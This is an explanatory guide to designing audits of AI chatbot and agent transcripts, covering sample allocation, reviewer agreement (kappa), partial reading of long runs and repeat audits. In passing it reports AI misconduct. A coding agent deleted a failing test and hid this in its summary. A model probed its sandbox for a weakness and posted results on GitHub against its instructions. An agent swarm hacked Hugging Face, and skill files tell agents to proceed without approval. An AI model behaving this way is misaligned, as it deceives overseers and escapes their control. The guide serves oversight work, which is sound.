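Sanko and Tian (2026) show how to manage samples drawn for different purposes in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*. They searched reusable instruction files for AI agents for lines that reduce human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without approval. They oversampled rare categories and used weights to correct for this. They reserved 400 labeled lines for testing their detector and analyzed the 500 most widely copied lines separately. They also kept at most two distinct lines per repository in each category, because a few large repositories contained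 many near-duplicates. An audit team could similarly limit the number of conversations per user, but its prevalence figure would then describe the reduced set rather than all traffic.

### An illustrative plan for 300 reviews

The team in the example deployment could divide its 300 reviews into three parts.

| Part | Reviews | How the team chooses them | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified random sample | 200 | 128 from the low band, 38 from the middle and 34 from the high | Prevalence, with its uncertainty |
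| Coverage | 60 | Conversations that least resemble the 200 | Kinds of harm, without rates |
| Second readings | 40 | Conversations from the 200 | How often reviewers disagree |

The team divides the 200 random reviews using the cautious rule from the discussion of strata, with half allocated in proportion to the bands' sizes and half split equally among the bands. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points. It would be 0.12 if the team divided all 300 reviews this way, so using 100 of them for the other two parts reduces precision only slightly.

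The team should find about seven harmful conversations in the random sample, nearly all from the high band. If it finds seven in the high band and none elsewhere, the estimated prevalence is 0.005 × 7/34, or 0.10%. The 128 low-band reviews are also a small elusion test, since their risk scores give the team no reason to suspect those conversations. If reviewers find no harm in them, the upper limit on prevalence in that band is 2.3%, or about 22,000 conversations. The team should publish this limit next to the estimate, because 0.10% alone sounds far more certain than it is.

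For the 60 coverage reviews, the team could embed descriptions of what the chatbot did and use *k*-center selection, starting from the 200 conversations already chosen. If a conversation is corrupted text, reviewers can skip it and take the next, because the team won't calculate a rate from these reviews. In the random sample, however, replacing an unwanted conversation would change the inclusion probabilities and could bias the estimate.

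The split of 200, 60 and 40 reviews suits a routine audit, in which the team wants a rough prevalence estimate and some chance of noticing a new kind of problem. These numbers are a choice and aren't derived from a theorem. A team investigating a known incident should move most of its reviews to conversations that resemble the incident. A team that expects to find nothing and needs the lowest possible upper bound on total harm would do better with 300 simple random reviews.

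### Reviewer disagreement

A second reviewer should reread every conversation in the random sample that the first reviewer marked harmful, plus a random selection of the others. For example, if the first reviewer marked seven of 200 conversations harmful, a second reviewer who rereads 40 would read those seven and 33 of the other 193.

The team must weight these results too. Suppose the second reviewer disagrees about one of the seven and one of the 33. The raw disagreement rate is 2/40, or 5%. But each of the 33 represents almost six conversations, so the estimated rate for the whole sample of 200 is

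(1 + 193 × 1/33) / 200 = 3.4%

Even if the second reviewer finds no harm in the 33 conversations, the first could still have missed harm in up to 8.7% of all the conversations marked harmless. Rereading 40 conversations can show that reviewers understand the rules differently, but it can't measure how often a careful reviewer overlooks something rare.

Simple agreement rates look better than they should when harm is rare. Suppose two people read the same 300 conversations and each marks one as harmful, but they choose different ones. They agree on 99.3% of the conversations and on none of the harmful ones. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

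*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if both people had assigned their labels at random, keeping the same number of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For these two reviewers, kappa is slightly below 0. In the mistreatment study, a person and a judge model agreed on 91% of the messages flagged for profanity, but kappa was only 0.62.

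Disagreement often comes from unclear rules. In Sanko and Tian's first full round of labeling, one of them and a language model reached a kappa of 0.67. Many of the disagreements concerned ordinary engineering instructions that only one of the two had counted as affecting oversight. The researchers rewrote the rules to begin with three questions, including whether the line concerned human control at all, and kappa rose to 0.80 in the next round and 0.82 in the last. Kappa for whether an instruction applied always or only under some condition rose from 0.17 to 0.75 and then 0.85. An audit team would benefit from testing its rules on a few practice transcripts before using any of the 300 reviews.

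Reviewers also need to work independently. In Sanko and Tian's study, a language model proposed labels for some of the lines, and a person reviewed them and changed only 8.4% in one set and 4.0% in another. The researchers didn't count these low rates as evidence of agreement, because seeing a proposed label can sway the reviewer. Dubois and colleagues likewise advise hiding the automated labels from human raters. In an audit, the second reviewer shouldn't see the first verdict either, and the harmful and harmless conversations should be shown in random order.

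### Long agent runs

A plan for people to review 300 conversations may be impossible to carry out with agent transcripts. Many transcripts in the AI Security Institute's study were as long as a novel. If each took five hours to read, 300 would take 1,500 hours.

Reading only the beginning and end of a transcript saves time, but an agent's closing summary may be the least reliable part. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but not in its summary.

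Reviewers can also read random segments of each run. Suppose each run has 100 segments, and the reviewers have time for 3,000. They could read 30 whole runs or ten random segments from each of 300 runs. If 5% of runs are harmful and the harm is visible in a single segment, they can expect to find 1.5 harmful runs either way. If the harm is visible in 20 of the 100 segments, they can expect to find about 14 by reading partial runs, because ten random segments have a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20. Partial reading is much better for habits that recur throughout a run.

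Showing a reviewer only part of a transcript works badly when the harm lies in the sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on GitHub. A reviewer who saw only the final submission might have thought it routine. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added monitoring that considers the whole run.

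To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be low severity. This test measures how well the system handles known problems, while an elusion test on ordinary runs could also turn up problems that nobody had seen before.

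People can have a model read long runs and point them to the important passages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 to have models analyze the evidence. METR warned that it might have missed errors in the analysis, and that one model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

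Dubois and colleagues recommend having the model cite the relevant part of the transcript, because models sometimes report things that aren't there. A person can then check each citation quickly. But citations can't reveal what the model left out, so the team should also read a few randomly chosen runs in full.

### Fixing the plan and repeating the audit

The team should write down its plan before anyone reads a transcript, since even an innocent change of plan can distort the result. Suppose a team reads random conversations from the example deployment until it finds a harmful one, then reports one divided by the number it read. If many teams did this, their estimates would average 1.05%, more than six times the true prevalence, because finding a harmful conversation early makes the estimate very high. A team could make a similar mistake by drawing a second sample because the first looked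 uninteresting.

The plan should state which dates and products the frame covers, what counts as harm, how many reviews each band gets and how reviewers will settle disagreements. It should also include a record of the random draw so that others can check it. Similarly, Sanko and Tian stored a timestamped digital fingerprint of their language model's labels before comparing those labels with the human ones.

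The team needs a fresh sample when the chatbot's model changes, because the old transcripts contain only the old model's replies. It also needs one when the users change, for example after a launch in a new country or the addition of a new tool. Before a model is released, there are no real transcripts to sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists other sources of evidence for such cases, including fixed tests, adversarial auditing and the deployment simulation.

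Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the whole setup whenever the model behind the automated reader changes, since another model may respond differently to the same instructions. Human standards may also drift as reviewers gain experience. To check for this, the team could have reviewers reread about 20 old transcripts at each audit without seeing the earlier verdicts. If they now mark more of those transcripts as harmful, at least part of any rise in prevalence may come from stricter reviewing.

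The team can't detect small changes by comparing two audits of this size. The difference between two independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.14 points, has a standard error of about 0.20, so the measured prevalence would have to change by about 0.4 points, more than twice its true value, for the team to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. A new trick found in the coverage reviews might therefore be an earlier sign of trouble than a change in the prevalence estimate.

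However, results from repeated audits can be combined. If four quarterly audits each found no harm in 128 low-band conversations, the 512 reviews together would lower that band's upper limit from 2.3% to 0.58%, or from about 22,000 conversations to about 5,500 per quarter. That limit would apply to the yearly average, assuming similar traffic each quarter. If harm began in the last quarter, that quarter's rate could still be well above the limit.
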